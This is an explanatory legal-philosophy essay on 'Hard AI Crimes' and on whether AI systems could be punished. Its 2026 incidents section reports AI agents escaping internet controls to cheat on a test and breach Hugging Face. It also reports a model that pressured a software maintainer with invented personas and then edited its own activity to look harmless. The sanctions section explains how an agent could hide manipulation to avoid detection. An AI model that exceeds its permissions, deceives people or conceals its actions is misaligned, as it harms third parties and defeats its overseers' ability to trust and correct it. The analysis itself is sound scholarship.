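# Hard AI crimes and whether to punish AI for them

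## What is a Hard AI Crime, and has one happened?

A Hard AI Crime is conduct by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would be a crime if a person had done it, but in which no identifiable person acted with criminal fault. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) named the problem, and its first example is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project. Every week the software received $100 in bitcoin, bought something from an online marketplace and had it shipped to a Swiss gallery for display. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the shopper and its purchases but later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to start a public debate.

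The shopper is a fairly easy case. Abbott and Sarch think that if the same thing had happened in the United States, prosecutors could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition. But suppose volunteers around the world had written the program together. Or suppose a company had built it to buy necessities for college dorms, and it had learned from its users' data that other websites were cheaper than Amazon and that "necessities" could cover a great deal. If the program then bought Ecstasy, and its developers could not reasonably have foreseen it, it would be much less clear whom to charge.

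### What a crime needs

Most crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. American law commonly sorts guilty states of mind into four grades, which come from the Model Penal Code, a template statute of 1962. A driver who kills a pedestrian acted with purpose if hitting the pedestrian was the aim, or a means to some further aim. The driver acted with knowledge if they only wanted to get away from the police but were practically certain they would hit someone on the way. The driver was reckless if they were aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and took it anyway, and negligent if they never noticed the risk but a reasonable person would have foreseen it and taken care.

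Negligence is the lowest of these grades, and some theorists think it should never be enough for a conviction. Harm caused without even negligence is ordinarily an accident rather than a crime, though a few offences, mostly minor ones, need no guilty mind. So whether someone has committed a crime often depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen.

Abbott and Sarch illustrate this with two expert programmers who separately write code for a self-driving car. Each programmer's code is sound, but the two pieces interact in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts. Neither programmer wanted this or knew of the risk, and a reasonable programmer in their place would not have known of it either, so neither is even criminally negligent. They might not owe damages under civil negligence law either. Yet a human driver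 who deliberately ran down people in striped shirts would clearly be committing a crime.

### When no culprit fits

Abbott and Sarch expect almost all AI crimes to be reducible, meaning the law can trace the harm to culpable acts by particular people. For example, if someone builds an AI to disable a car's safety features, that person has committed a crime and the AI is only the tool, like a rock used to hit a stranger.

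They list three grounds on which the law might treat an AI crime as irreducible. The first is an enforcement problem, where a culprit exists but the police cannot find them, as with the anonymous author of a computer virus. The second is that tracing the harm may be impractical, because thousands of people contributed to the software, nobody can work out who contributed what, or the relevant people acted far away or long ago. The third is legal policy. A court might trace the harm but find only several minor acts of carelessness that combined badly, none serious enough to deserve a conviction.

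Their analysis sets aside enforcement problems early, since police also fail to catch people when no AI is involved. This narrows the definition to the cases that pose a problem for criminal law theory, where even a perfect investigation would find nobody to convict. It excludes a virus author who got away, although "no identifiable person," read literally, would cover that case.

A sceptic will reply that some person is always at fault. People write, train and release software, so a thorough enough search will find a tester who skipped a check or a manager who set an unreasonable deadline. Critics of corporate criminal liability have long made the same argument about companies. They say that after any oil spill, a determined investigator can find one more careless person, a little less directly involved or further back in time.

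Abbott and Sarch do not deny that such people exist, but they argue that a decent system of criminal law leaves some harms without a guilty individual. They call these shortfalls "culpability deficits", adapting an idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. To guarantee a human culprit for every harm, a legislature would have to criminalise momentary lapses of attention, poor choices about how to spend one's time, and not being critical enough of groupthink. Police would then have grounds to investigate the internal life of any organisation whose software went wrong, which would be invasive, threaten freedom of expression and association, and invite abuse.

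This argument seems right about small lapses, but it doesn't apply to a developer who ignored a serious and known danger. In a footnote, Abbott and Sarch also raise, but don't resolve, the possibility that when everyone involved has a good excuse, there is less blame overall and no missing share for a company or a machine to carry.

### Two cases under existing law

Criminal law has some tools for dealing with unexpected harm. Suppose hackers use an AI to drain a fund of currency, and the AI unforeseeably shuts down an electrical grid, causing widespread harm. The hackers are guilty of theft, or of attempted theft if the plan failed. Under ordinary principles, they are not also criminally liable for the blackout. Crimes such as manslaughter require the harm to be a reasonably foreseeable type of result of the defendant's actions, and the blackout was not.

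Constructive liability gets around that obstacle. The standard example is felony murder. A burglar breaks into a house he believes is empty, but the owner is at home and dies of a heart attack from fright. The burglar can be guilty of murder without having intended or foreseen any death, because the law builds the more serious offence from a base crime (the burglary), which requires mens rea, and its result (the death), which does not. If people died in the blackout, and the attempted theft was a felony, the hackers might be guilty in the same way. Felony murder does not cover damaged property, so Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence with the same structure for people who cause harm through criminal uses of AI.

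Constructive liability fits this case less well than they suggest, though. They cite the legal theorist A. P. Simester, who argues that such liability is fair when the base crime typically carries a risk of the general kind of harm that resulted. Burglary carries a risk that somebody gets hurt, but it's much less obvious that stealing currency by computer typically carries a risk of blackouts. Still, the hackers set out to commit a crime, which gives a prosecutor a starting point.

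The "Harvard Automated Shopper" offers no such starting point. In this invented case, Harvard uses an AI to buy class materials for incoming students. The AI trains on online student discussions of engineering projects, and from these it unforeseeably learns to buy radioactive material on the dark web and ship it to student housing. Students die. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and so did Harvard. A prosecutor could try four routes:

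- Innocent agency makes a person liable for a crime committed through someone who lacks the capacity for guilt, as when an adult has a five-year-old deliver drugs. It requires that the adult intend the result, or at least know that it will happen. No one at Harvard did.
- Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk. No one was aware of one.
- Negligence requires a risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and the case stipulates that this risk was unforeseeable.
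- Constructive liability needs a base crime to build on. Buying textbooks with software is not a crime.

Abbott and Sarch reject expanding negligence to make it a crime to build a system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, even if nobody could foresee which harm, because every technology carries some risk. They say most of the early developers of the internet would probably have been guilty of such a crime.

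The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "unforeseeable", and whether a harm is unforeseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. It would be hard to predict that a shopping program would send radioactive material to a dormitory, but easier to predict that a program with a budget and access to the dark web might buy something illegal, especially after the Random Darknet Shopper. The more often AI systems misbehave in some way, the harder it gets for the next developer to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

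### A narrower definition

The car in the striped-shirt case aims at its victims. The Harvard shopper does not. For Abbott and Sarch both count as Hard AI Crimes, because their definition turns on the absence of a guilty human. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, add a condition on the machine's side. They reserve "AI crime" for acts that an AI agent performs intentionally, since otherwise there would be no way to tell an AI crime from an accident. The agent must also choose its own means to the goal it has received, with no human involved in its decisions, and the people behind it must neither have intended the crime nor have been able reasonably to foresee it. On this view the students' deaths look more like a terrible accident, because the shopper was not trying to kill anybody. At most its illegal purchase would qualify. (Whether software can intend anything is a question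 for later.)

Nerantzi and Sartor's main example is Navinder Sarao, who in 2010 traded from his parents' house in Britain using an algorithm for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel. They say this triggered that year's "flash crash", with losses of about one trillion dollars in 20 minutes. The algorithm was fast and complicated, but it carried out a strategy that Sarao had chosen, and it left a digital trail that led investigators to him.

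Suppose that, instead of Sarao, the trader were a software agent whose only instruction is to maximise profit. It learns from market data and the results of its own past trades. In time it may discover that spoofing is profitable and start doing it on purpose. The firm that runs it never chose the strategy and, by assumption, could not reasonably have expected it. European market abuse law makes intentional manipulation a crime, but here only the software has anything like that intention.

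In *Crimes without criminals*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2025) sort harms from AI systems into easy, medium and hard cases, and argue that only the hard ones leave a gap in culpability. Sarao's spoofing would presumably be an easy case, and the self-taught trader is their example of a hard one. But the self-taught trader and the Harvard shopper are both hypothetical, and they are hard cases partly because the people who devised them stipulated it. In a real case, somebody would have to prove that the humans could not have foreseen the harm.

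### The incidents of 2026

In 2019 Abbott and Sarch could not point to a high-profile Hard AI Crime, which was one of their reasons for advising against drastic legal change. There are better candidates now. During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that around 700 agents took part in the attack.

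Slabe argues that a human who did this would have committed a series of offences, but that no existing offence squarely fits when AI agents do it. An AI is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. American law can hold a company liable for crimes its employees commit on the job, and English law can hold it liable for crimes its senior managers commit. Both require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI is neither an employee nor a manager. Slabe is arguing for a new corporate offence, and no court has tested this reading of the law, but what Slabe describes closely matches the definition of a Hard AI Crime.

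OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports part of it. It describes the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also quotes reasoning in which an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and kept weighing the attack against the goal of finding a solution. The wider group of agents went ahead with the attack over the following days. This is at least some evidence of the kind of intention Nerantzi and Sartor require.

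But the same report describes many human choices. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It set extremely hard tasks. None of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. In late May, an internal team had noticed some message-board activity and forbidden internet access. OpenAI writes that the wider implications were not yet understood, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed.

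Those choices make the harm traceable, but a crime is reducible only if the law can trace it to *culpable* acts of particular people. Somebody would have to have been aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, or to have overlooked one that a reasonable person in that job would have seen. This is hard to establish for any one person when knowledge is spread over several teams. There would also have to be an offence for which carelessness is enough. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, so a careless choice about a test environment would not amount to hacking. The public record doesn't settle whether anyone was at fault, and the inquiry is not over. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 under the state's consumer-protection laws.

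The other candidate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented several fake people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but a person who did the same could still be charged with an attempted crime.

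Here too, the set-up contributed a lot to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

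The evidence on foreseeability is mixed. AISI writes that the extent and severity of the behaviour surprised it, and that the configuration it chose had been common practice in such tests. Common practice is a decent argument against negligence, but not a conclusive one, because a whole field can be careless. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that incident, and others involving its models, partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in documents it published with earlier models. So people in the field knew of the general tendencies, but the particular act, a campaign of fake identities against a stranger, was new. Criminal law has no crisp rule for this problem of description, which also came up with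 the Harvard shopper.

The model's state of mind is also unclear. Researchers at the institute replayed the test in simulation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In a human defendant, an honest belief that the victim was not real would be a strong defence to a charge that requires intent. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which makes the belief look less like an honest mistake.

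Four other incidents look closer to accidents, and a human mistake explains much more of what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

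None of the 2026 incidents is clearly a Hard AI Crime. The conduct in the Hugging Face and AISI cases would be criminal in a person, and no human seems to have wanted it. It is still unclear whether some human was reckless or negligent and, if so, whether any offence would cover that. Both incidents also happened in tests where people had deliberately removed safeguards, which gives a prosecutor a stronger case than if an ordinary product had gone wrong. After July 2026, it will be difficult for anyone running a similar test to say that nobody could have known. Fewer harms should therefore be irreducible on the ground that nobody could foresee them. This will have less effect on harms that come from many small lapses, or from more people than a court can sort through.

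If a Hard AI Crime occurs, Abbott and Sarch would ask three questions before punishing the AI: whether punishment would bring enough benefit, chiefly by reducing harm; whether it would respect the limits of justice, such as the rule that nobody may be punished more than their culpability deserves; and whether some other response, including doing nothing, would be better. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that punishment is not justified, because less disruptive measures aimed at people and companies would bring much the same benefits.

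## What would punishing an AI achieve?

Punishing people can reduce crime. Prison stops offenders from committing more crimes for a while, training may change how they live afterwards, and the threat of punishment gives them and everyone else a reason to obey the law. Punishment also publicly condemns what the offender did, and many people think that giving offenders what they deserve is valuable in itself. Abbott and Sarch assume that a case for punishing AI must rest mainly on reducing harm. But an owner or a regulator can prevent some harm by switching off or retraining a dangerous system, without convicting it of a crime. That leaves deterrence and public condemnation as the main benefits that punishment might add.

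### Deterring the people behind the machine

Peter Asaro, a media studies professor who writes about robots and law, objects that deterrence makes no sense for machines. In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, he argues that it works only on moral agents who can see that their own choices resemble those of someone who has already been punished. A court order to delete another shopping program would not change how the Harvard shopper behaves.

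Abbott and Sarch mostly accept this. Someone could program an AI to adapt its behaviour after a conviction, but they suspect it would work better to program it to obey the law in the first place. Their reply is that punishing one offender can also deter others, even when the offender is beyond deterring. They take this point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Jeremy Bentham had argued that it is useless to punish the insane, since threats don't work on them. Hart answered that punishing them might still make sane people obey the law more. (There are other good reasons not to do it.)

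In the same way, a court order to destroy an AI, which *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) calls the "robot death penalty", would take away the money its developers, owners or users were making from it. The risk of losing that money would give them a reason to avoid AI systems that cause especially serious harm. Abbott and Sarch add that the effect might be stronger if the law required some AI systems to hold their own funds, or if owners had to pay the penalty.

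Fining those people would mostly do the same. An owner who loses a trading system worth $10 million is about as badly off as one who pays a $10 million fine, and has about as much reason to be careful next time. A fine also has some advantages. A court can match it to the harm, whereas a system's price is a poor guide to how much damage it can do, and the money can go to the victims. Because software is easy to copy, deleting one copy may cost the owner almost nothing, but deleting every copy of a popular model would hurt many people who had nothing to do with the crime.

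This substitution has a precedent in the old English law of deodands, which Mulligan (2018) describes in *Revenge against Robots*. The Crown could take an object that had caused someone's death, but usually the jury put a value on the object and the owner paid that amount instead.

Destroying an AI system is a better deterrent than a fine when the owner is anonymous or has no money, because even an owner the court cannot find loses the use of the system. If the system has no owner, shutting it down can prevent a repeat, but there may be nobody to deter.

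In a Hard AI Crime, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, so it isn't obvious what the threat of either penalty would make a developer do differently. Developers might test more, watch their systems more closely after release, or keep some of them off the market. That caution would prevent some harm, but some of it would only deprive society of useful products. Mulligan expects owners to train and control a robot more carefully if they risk losing it. But Mulligan also discusses civil asset forfeiture, in which the state takes property used in a crime even from innocent owners, and sees little evidence that the extra vigilance is worth the harm to those owners.

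### Condemning the machine

Asaro doubts that kicking a robot would achieve retribution, reform or deterrence. Mulligan treats deterrence as a side benefit and replies that the main purpose is to satisfy the victim. If a driver hits you and walks away, and a charity pays all your costs faster than any court would, you might still feel that something was missing, because the driver never had to answer for it. Mulligan thinks you want your standing restored in relation to the person who wronged you.

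Holding a robot's manufacturer responsible for the harm may not satisfy victims. Mulligan gives the example of a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and its programmers can't explain it. Mulligan argues that the robot causes the damage in much the same way that a dog causes a bite, and that victims can't simply choose to get their satisfaction from somebody else. The most satisfying remedy might be an early medieval one, in which the victim or the victim's family received the animal or object that had done the damage. They could then use the robot or smash it.

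However, the psychology Mulligan cites is not very encouraging. One study found that taking revenge can prolong people's bad feelings, because it keeps them thinking about the offence. Another found that revenge satisfied people when the offender both suffered and understood why. A robot does not suffer, and Mulligan accepts that it may not be able to recognise its wrong in a way humans appreciate. Mulligan therefore wants a court or some other public authority to endorse the punishment, since victims also get satisfaction when other people agree that they were wronged. This seems right, but a court could announce that a victim was wronged without doing anything to the robot.

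Abbott and Sarch also consider an argument about the law's legitimacy. Some legal theorists hold that the law should punish companies because ordinary people blame companies and lose respect for a legal system that ignores their sense of right and wrong. If that is true, the argument may be even stronger for robots that engineers have designed to seem human.

People seem to apply moral standards to machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story in which a human employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Overall, participants rated the action about equally wrong in all three cases. Whether the polluter knew what the fertiliser would do affected their ratings much more. But people can judge a robot's action wrong without losing faith in courts that don't convict it, and the legitimacy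 argument needs evidence that they would lose faith.

### The retribution gap

A different worry is that there will be a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but find no fitting target. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers, as in a Hard AI Crime, will often deserve little or no blame.

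Danaher's evidence for the first step includes experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms even at a cost to themselves. In other studies, people say they favour deterrence but set punishments by what the offender deserves. Danaher also recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, penalties on banks did not satisfy much of the public, who wanted individual bankers punished. This last example suggests that convicting software may not satisfy the public either.

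Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution could deny that there is any gap, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. The danger is that frustrated people will punish somebody who doesn't deserve it. One solution would be to let them punish the robot. People might learn to treat robots the way Basil Fawlty treats his car in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, when it breaks down and he thrashes it with a branch. Danaher thinks we would only be fooling ourselves. It would also give manufacturers a reason to build robots that attract blame, so that the manufacturers could avoid it.

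Some evidence suggests that machines can shield people in this way. *Hiding Behind Machines*, by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. If convicting the machine had a similar effect, it would undermine the deterrence that Abbott and Sarch hope for. So although Danaher's argument is a good reason to expect demands for punishing AI, it is not a reason to meet them.

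Abbott and Sarch have their own doubts about the expressive benefits. They worry that punishing AI to please people who want retaliation would be like giving in to mob justice, and would encourage more such demands. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that if it is unjust for a population to demand blood, it is also unjust for the law to supply it. This objection is weaker for AI than for people. Mob justice usually wrongs the person punished, but Abbott and Sarch hold that AI systems have no interests or well-being, so the only victims would be innocent owners and users. Punishing AI could still encourage more demands for retaliation, however.

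They also worry that cruelty to machines could make people crueler to each other. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher, has argued on similar grounds for protecting robots from abuse. Mulligan replies that torturing an innocent robot may be bad for the torturer, but a formal punishment after a real injury may help a victim recover some self-confidence. It would take experiments to find out whether this is right. Finally, a trial might suggest that an AI is responsible for its actions in the same way a human is, which could strengthen the case for giving it rights.

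### What people say they want

The best evidence on public attitudes comes from a survey by Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about one harmful act in medicine or war. The culprit was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised by a person or completely autonomous. Participants rated how much the culprit deserved punishment on a four-point scale.

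Participants wanted to punish the machines, but less than the humans. The average desired punishment was 1.42 for AI programs and robots and 2.41 for people. Participants wanted somewhat more punishment for autonomous culprits than for supervised ones, and it made little difference whether the machine had a body. They also thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done.

Before reading the story, participants whose culprit was a machine answered general questions about punishing machines on a five-point scale, where a negative score meant disagreement. On average, they didn't think punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They did think the machine could learn from its mistakes (+0.55), but people who believed this didn't want more punishment than people who doubted it. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96),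 which a machine would need to pay compensation. Lima and colleagues found similar results in a smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people.

Many people, then, want a punishment that they don't expect to work. This supports Danaher's prediction of a gap, but it is less relevant to Abbott and Sarch's argument, because the deterrence question was about the machine, not its developers. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to send a message to other humans. Participants also thought that the people and companies around the machine, such as its manufacturer, were responsible and deserved punishment. A legislator would most want to know whether punishing those people and companies would make the public less eager to punish the machine, but the survey did not test this.

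Newer experiments count against the idea that punishing machines satisfies victims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam (2026) found that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it, but feel less that justice has been done than when they punish a human. Follow-up studies replicated some but not all of these findings. Mulligan could still say that a little satisfaction is better than none. But if a blameworthy human is available, victims will probably get more satisfaction from seeing that person punished. In a Hard AI Crime there is no such person, so the fair comparison is between punishing the AI and offering victims an apology, compensation or a public finding of what went wrong.

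Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review the research and conclude that very few studies examine what punishment the public would accept. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to AI harm leaves victims and onlookers unsatisfied. Nobody knows whether people would regard deleting a program, or putting it to work for the community, as punishment. Findings about robots may not apply to software without a body, and it is unclear whether people who blame the AI blame its developers less.

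They also point out that people may not act on their considered opinions. In an experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, participants discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of some money. They gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. A survey like Lima and colleagues' would probably miss this kind of spite.

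### A penalty for machines that calculate

Nerantzi and Sartor think Asaro is wrong about one kind of machine. Some AI agents choose whatever action has the highest expected value according to a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. Nerantzi and Sartor call such an agent a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. It has no conscience to appeal to, but it will avoid a crime whose expected losses outweigh its expected gains.

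Nerantzi and Sartor propose a separate system of sanctions, outside criminal law, for AI agents that commit hard AI crimes. A sanction would require that the agent acted intentionally, but not that it was to blame, and courts would still judge the humans involved under the ordinary rules. The idea comes from the economic theory of crime, which Gary Becker developed in the late 1960s and which treats punishment as a price. Critics say that real criminals don't calculate like that, and that it is wrong to use people merely to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor agree with both criticisms where humans are concerned, but think neither applies to a machine that its designers built to calculate and that has no moral rights.

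Their example is again the self-taught trader, which can manipulate the market or trade honestly. Honest trading earns 2 units. Manipulation earns 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages the trader's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the trader manipulates. If detected manipulation also carries a sanction of 100, the payoff from being caught falls to −92 and the expected value of manipulation falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−92) = −10.4, so it trades honestly.

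The same numbers also show how large the sanction has to be. At a 20% chance of detection, any sanction above 38 is enough. The less likely detection is, the larger the sanction must be:

| Chance of detection | Sanction needed to make honest trading the better choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 14 |
| 20% | more than 38 |
| 10% | more than 78 |
| 1% | more than 798 |

A sanction of 100 stops working once the chance of detection falls below about 7.8%. Even at 20% detection, it wouldn't deter an agent that could make more than 22.4 units by manipulating the market. Nerantzi and Sartor don't want to solve this with enormous penalties, partly because the authorities will sometimes accuse an innocent agent.

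More seriously, their model assumes that the agent can predict the chance of detection but can't influence it. A capable agent may be able to hide what it does. Suppose it could spend 1 unit on hiding the manipulation to cut the chance of detection from 20% to 5%. Even with the sanction of 100, manipulation would then be worth 3.9, which is again more than honest trading. This is a realistic concern, since in the British test of July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code. A penalty that depends on detection therefore gives an agent a reason to get better at concealment as well as a reason to avoid the crime.

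Somebody also has to put the sanction into the agent's calculations. Nerantzi and Sartor describe an agent that counts only its user's interests, so a fine would affect its decisions if the user had to pay, which they say might happen. They would also require those who deploy such agents to build in some mechanism for obeying the law. The regime would then work through people, because the user faces a fine, the deployer has a legal duty, and the agent avoids crime because somebody designed it to.

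A designer who has to write the sanction into the agent anyway could simply forbid the crime instead. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that deployers could satisfy the duty in that way, but they give several reasons for having the agent weigh penalties. Such an agent needs only one mechanism for making decisions, whereas an agent that obeys prohibitions needs a second one that can overrule the first. Weighing penalties would also work in civil law, where it is sometimes better for everyone if a party breaks a contract and pays compensation. A heavy penalty also leaves room for emergencies, in which breaking the law may be justified. And the law already has to deal with people who obey it only to avoid the penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor also suggest a hybrid agent, which would treat the most serious crimes, such as homicide, as absolutely forbidden and lesser ones as heavily penalized.

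The argument from civil law is good, but it doesn't carry over to crime. Nerantzi and Sartor themselves say that the aim with crimes like market manipulation is to prevent them altogether, but an agent that weighs a penalty against profit will commit the crime whenever the profit is large enough. They admit that such a penalty is an imperfect substitute for judging emergencies, and a large profit for one trader doesn't mean that anyone else faces an emergency.

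Forbidding the crime is also difficult. Lemley and Casey warn that it will often be hard to order a robot to abstain from some behaviour. Abbott and Sarch note that it is fairly easy to program a car never to run a red light, but much harder to program it to do so only in an emergency. Pricing the crime has the same difficulty, because the agent has to recognise that a series of trades amounts to manipulation before it can attach a cost of 100 to it.

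In 2024, Nerantzi and Sartor wrote that agents of the kind they describe were still rare and mostly found in laboratories and universities. The agents in the incidents of 2026 ran on language models, which have no explicit table of outcomes where a designer could enter a sanction. A developer could tell such a model about a penalty in its instructions, or penalise lawbreaking during training. The arithmetic can't predict whether the model would then obey the law when it thought nobody was watching, so researchers would have to test that in experiments.

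## Can a machine be guilty, and can it be punished?

Even if punishing an AI did some good, many lawyers would say that it makes no more sense than punishing a lawnmower, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to convict. Abbott and Sarch call this the eligibility challenge. It is separate from any concern about unfairness to the machine. They assume that AI systems feel nothing and have no well-being, so the desert constraint, the rule against undeserved punishment, doesn't protect them.

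The narrow form of the challenge is that most crimes require a mental state such as intent or knowledge, and a machine has none. Convicting a machine anyway would violate the principle of legality, under which the prosecution must prove every element of a crime. The broad form is that criminal law exists to condemn culpable wrongdoing, and only something with the capacity to weigh reasons for and against an action can be culpable. This is why the law excuses young children, even when they meant to do what they did.

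Gabriel Hallevy, perhaps the best-known defender of punishing AI, argues that if a system meets every external and internal element of an offence, the law has no reason not to hold it liable, as it does companies. Ying Hu makes a narrower case, limited to robots that make significant moral decisions, can communicate them to people, and act without immediate human supervision. Hu thinks such robots could be morally responsible. Abbott and Sarch claim only that the law could treat some machines as culpable, and suggest three ways to do it.

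### Borrowing a human's guilty mind

The simplest way to attribute a mental state to an AI is to copy company law. Under the American doctrine of respondeat superior, a court can attribute an employee's mental state to the company if the employee was doing their job and acting for the company's benefit. A court could likewise attribute the intentions of a developer, owner or user to an AI.

This approach adds little when a developer intended the harm, because a court can already convict the developer. It fails in a Hard AI Crime because, as Abbott and Sarch accept, there is no human guilty mind to attribute to the AI. They also mention a looser rule, based on the idea that a company "knows" whatever it culpably prevented itself from learning. Under this rule, a court could treat an AI as careless if its developers tested it carelessly, but that still requires a careless human.

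A deeper problem with comparing AI to companies is that a company consists of people and acts only through them, while an AI does neither, as Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* If a racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages and later gives up those beliefs, the software goes on discriminating. But if everyone in a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, they would start removing its racist policies. Similarly, punishing a company can push its shareholders to supervise the managers better, but an AI has no members who could respond this way.

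Bhargava and Velasquez criticise Hallevy and several other writers rather than Abbott and Sarch, and they discuss moral responsibility, not criminal liability. They also go too far when they say that punishing an AI would do little to deter its engineer and could not hurt innocent people. Owners and users can lose money when a court destroys an AI, even though they aren't parts of it. But their main point still holds. Company law is a precedent for convicting something that isn't human, but it is no evidence that a machine can do what the people inside a company do.

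They don't conclude that machines can never be responsible. In their view, a company nearly always has an excuse, because its members made it act as it did. An autonomous AI doesn't have this excuse, so they think it may be easier to argue directly that an AI is responsible than to argue from the case of companies.

### Offences that need no guilty mind

Alternatively, a legislature could create strict liability offences that only an AI can commit. The prosecution would have to prove that the system caused a specified harm, but not that it intended or knew anything. The usual objection to strict liability, which the legal philosopher Antony Duff raises, is that it brands innocent people as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch reply that it does no such injustice to a machine that has no interests.

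Even strict liability requires a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep, and on one account that Abbott and Sarch quote, an act is voluntary only if conscious mental representations guide it. By that standard, nothing an AI does is voluntary. A legislature could exempt AI offences from this requirement. It could also impose a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms, so that a system that caused one would be guilty of an omission.

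Either change would make it possible to convict a machine. But a criminal conviction condemns the defendant, and that condemnation would lose some of its force if courts also convicted machines that had done nothing culpable. Abbott and Sarch admit that this could undermine the expressive benefits of punishing AI, which are one of the main reasons to consider it. Strict liability also answers only the narrow challenge, because it removes the need to prove a mental state but doesn't make the machine any better at weighing reasons.

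### Finding intent in behaviour

Abbott and Sarch's most ambitious suggestion is to define guilty mental states for machines directly. They start from the view that people are criminally culpable when their actions show insufficient regard for interests that the law protects. Culpability normally depends on whether a person's conduct was consistent with giving those interests enough weight, not on whether they obeyed the law out of kindness or fear.

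A company fails this test if its employees learn that waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water and the company carries on as before, because it has given the townspeople's health too little weight. Abbott and Sarch think an AI could fail in the same way if its designers had made it able to take account of human interests and legal requirements, but it acted as if those hardly mattered.

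Oddly, that condition means a machine couldn't be culpable, however much harm it did, if its developer never gave it any ability to consider the law.

A court would also need to decide which mental state the machine had. To define purpose, Abbott and Sarch use the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that people who intend an outcome guide their conduct towards it, look for ways to make it more likely, and adjust when something gets in the way. For example, a driver who wants to hit a pedestrian turns the wheel to follow when the pedestrian steps aside, but a driver who merely expects to hit one doesn't. So the court would ask whether the AI was adjusting its behaviour to make the harm more likely, either as a goal or as a means to one.

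Abbott and Sarch apply this to a self-driving car whose goal is to reduce shadows on the road, because fewer shadows improve other measures of reliable driving. Pedestrians cast shadows, so the car hits them. Abbott and Sarch suspect that it does so on purpose, as a means to its other goals, just as someone who kills a relative for an inheritance kills on purpose. One could instead say that the car aims only to reduce shadows and that the injuries are a side effect.

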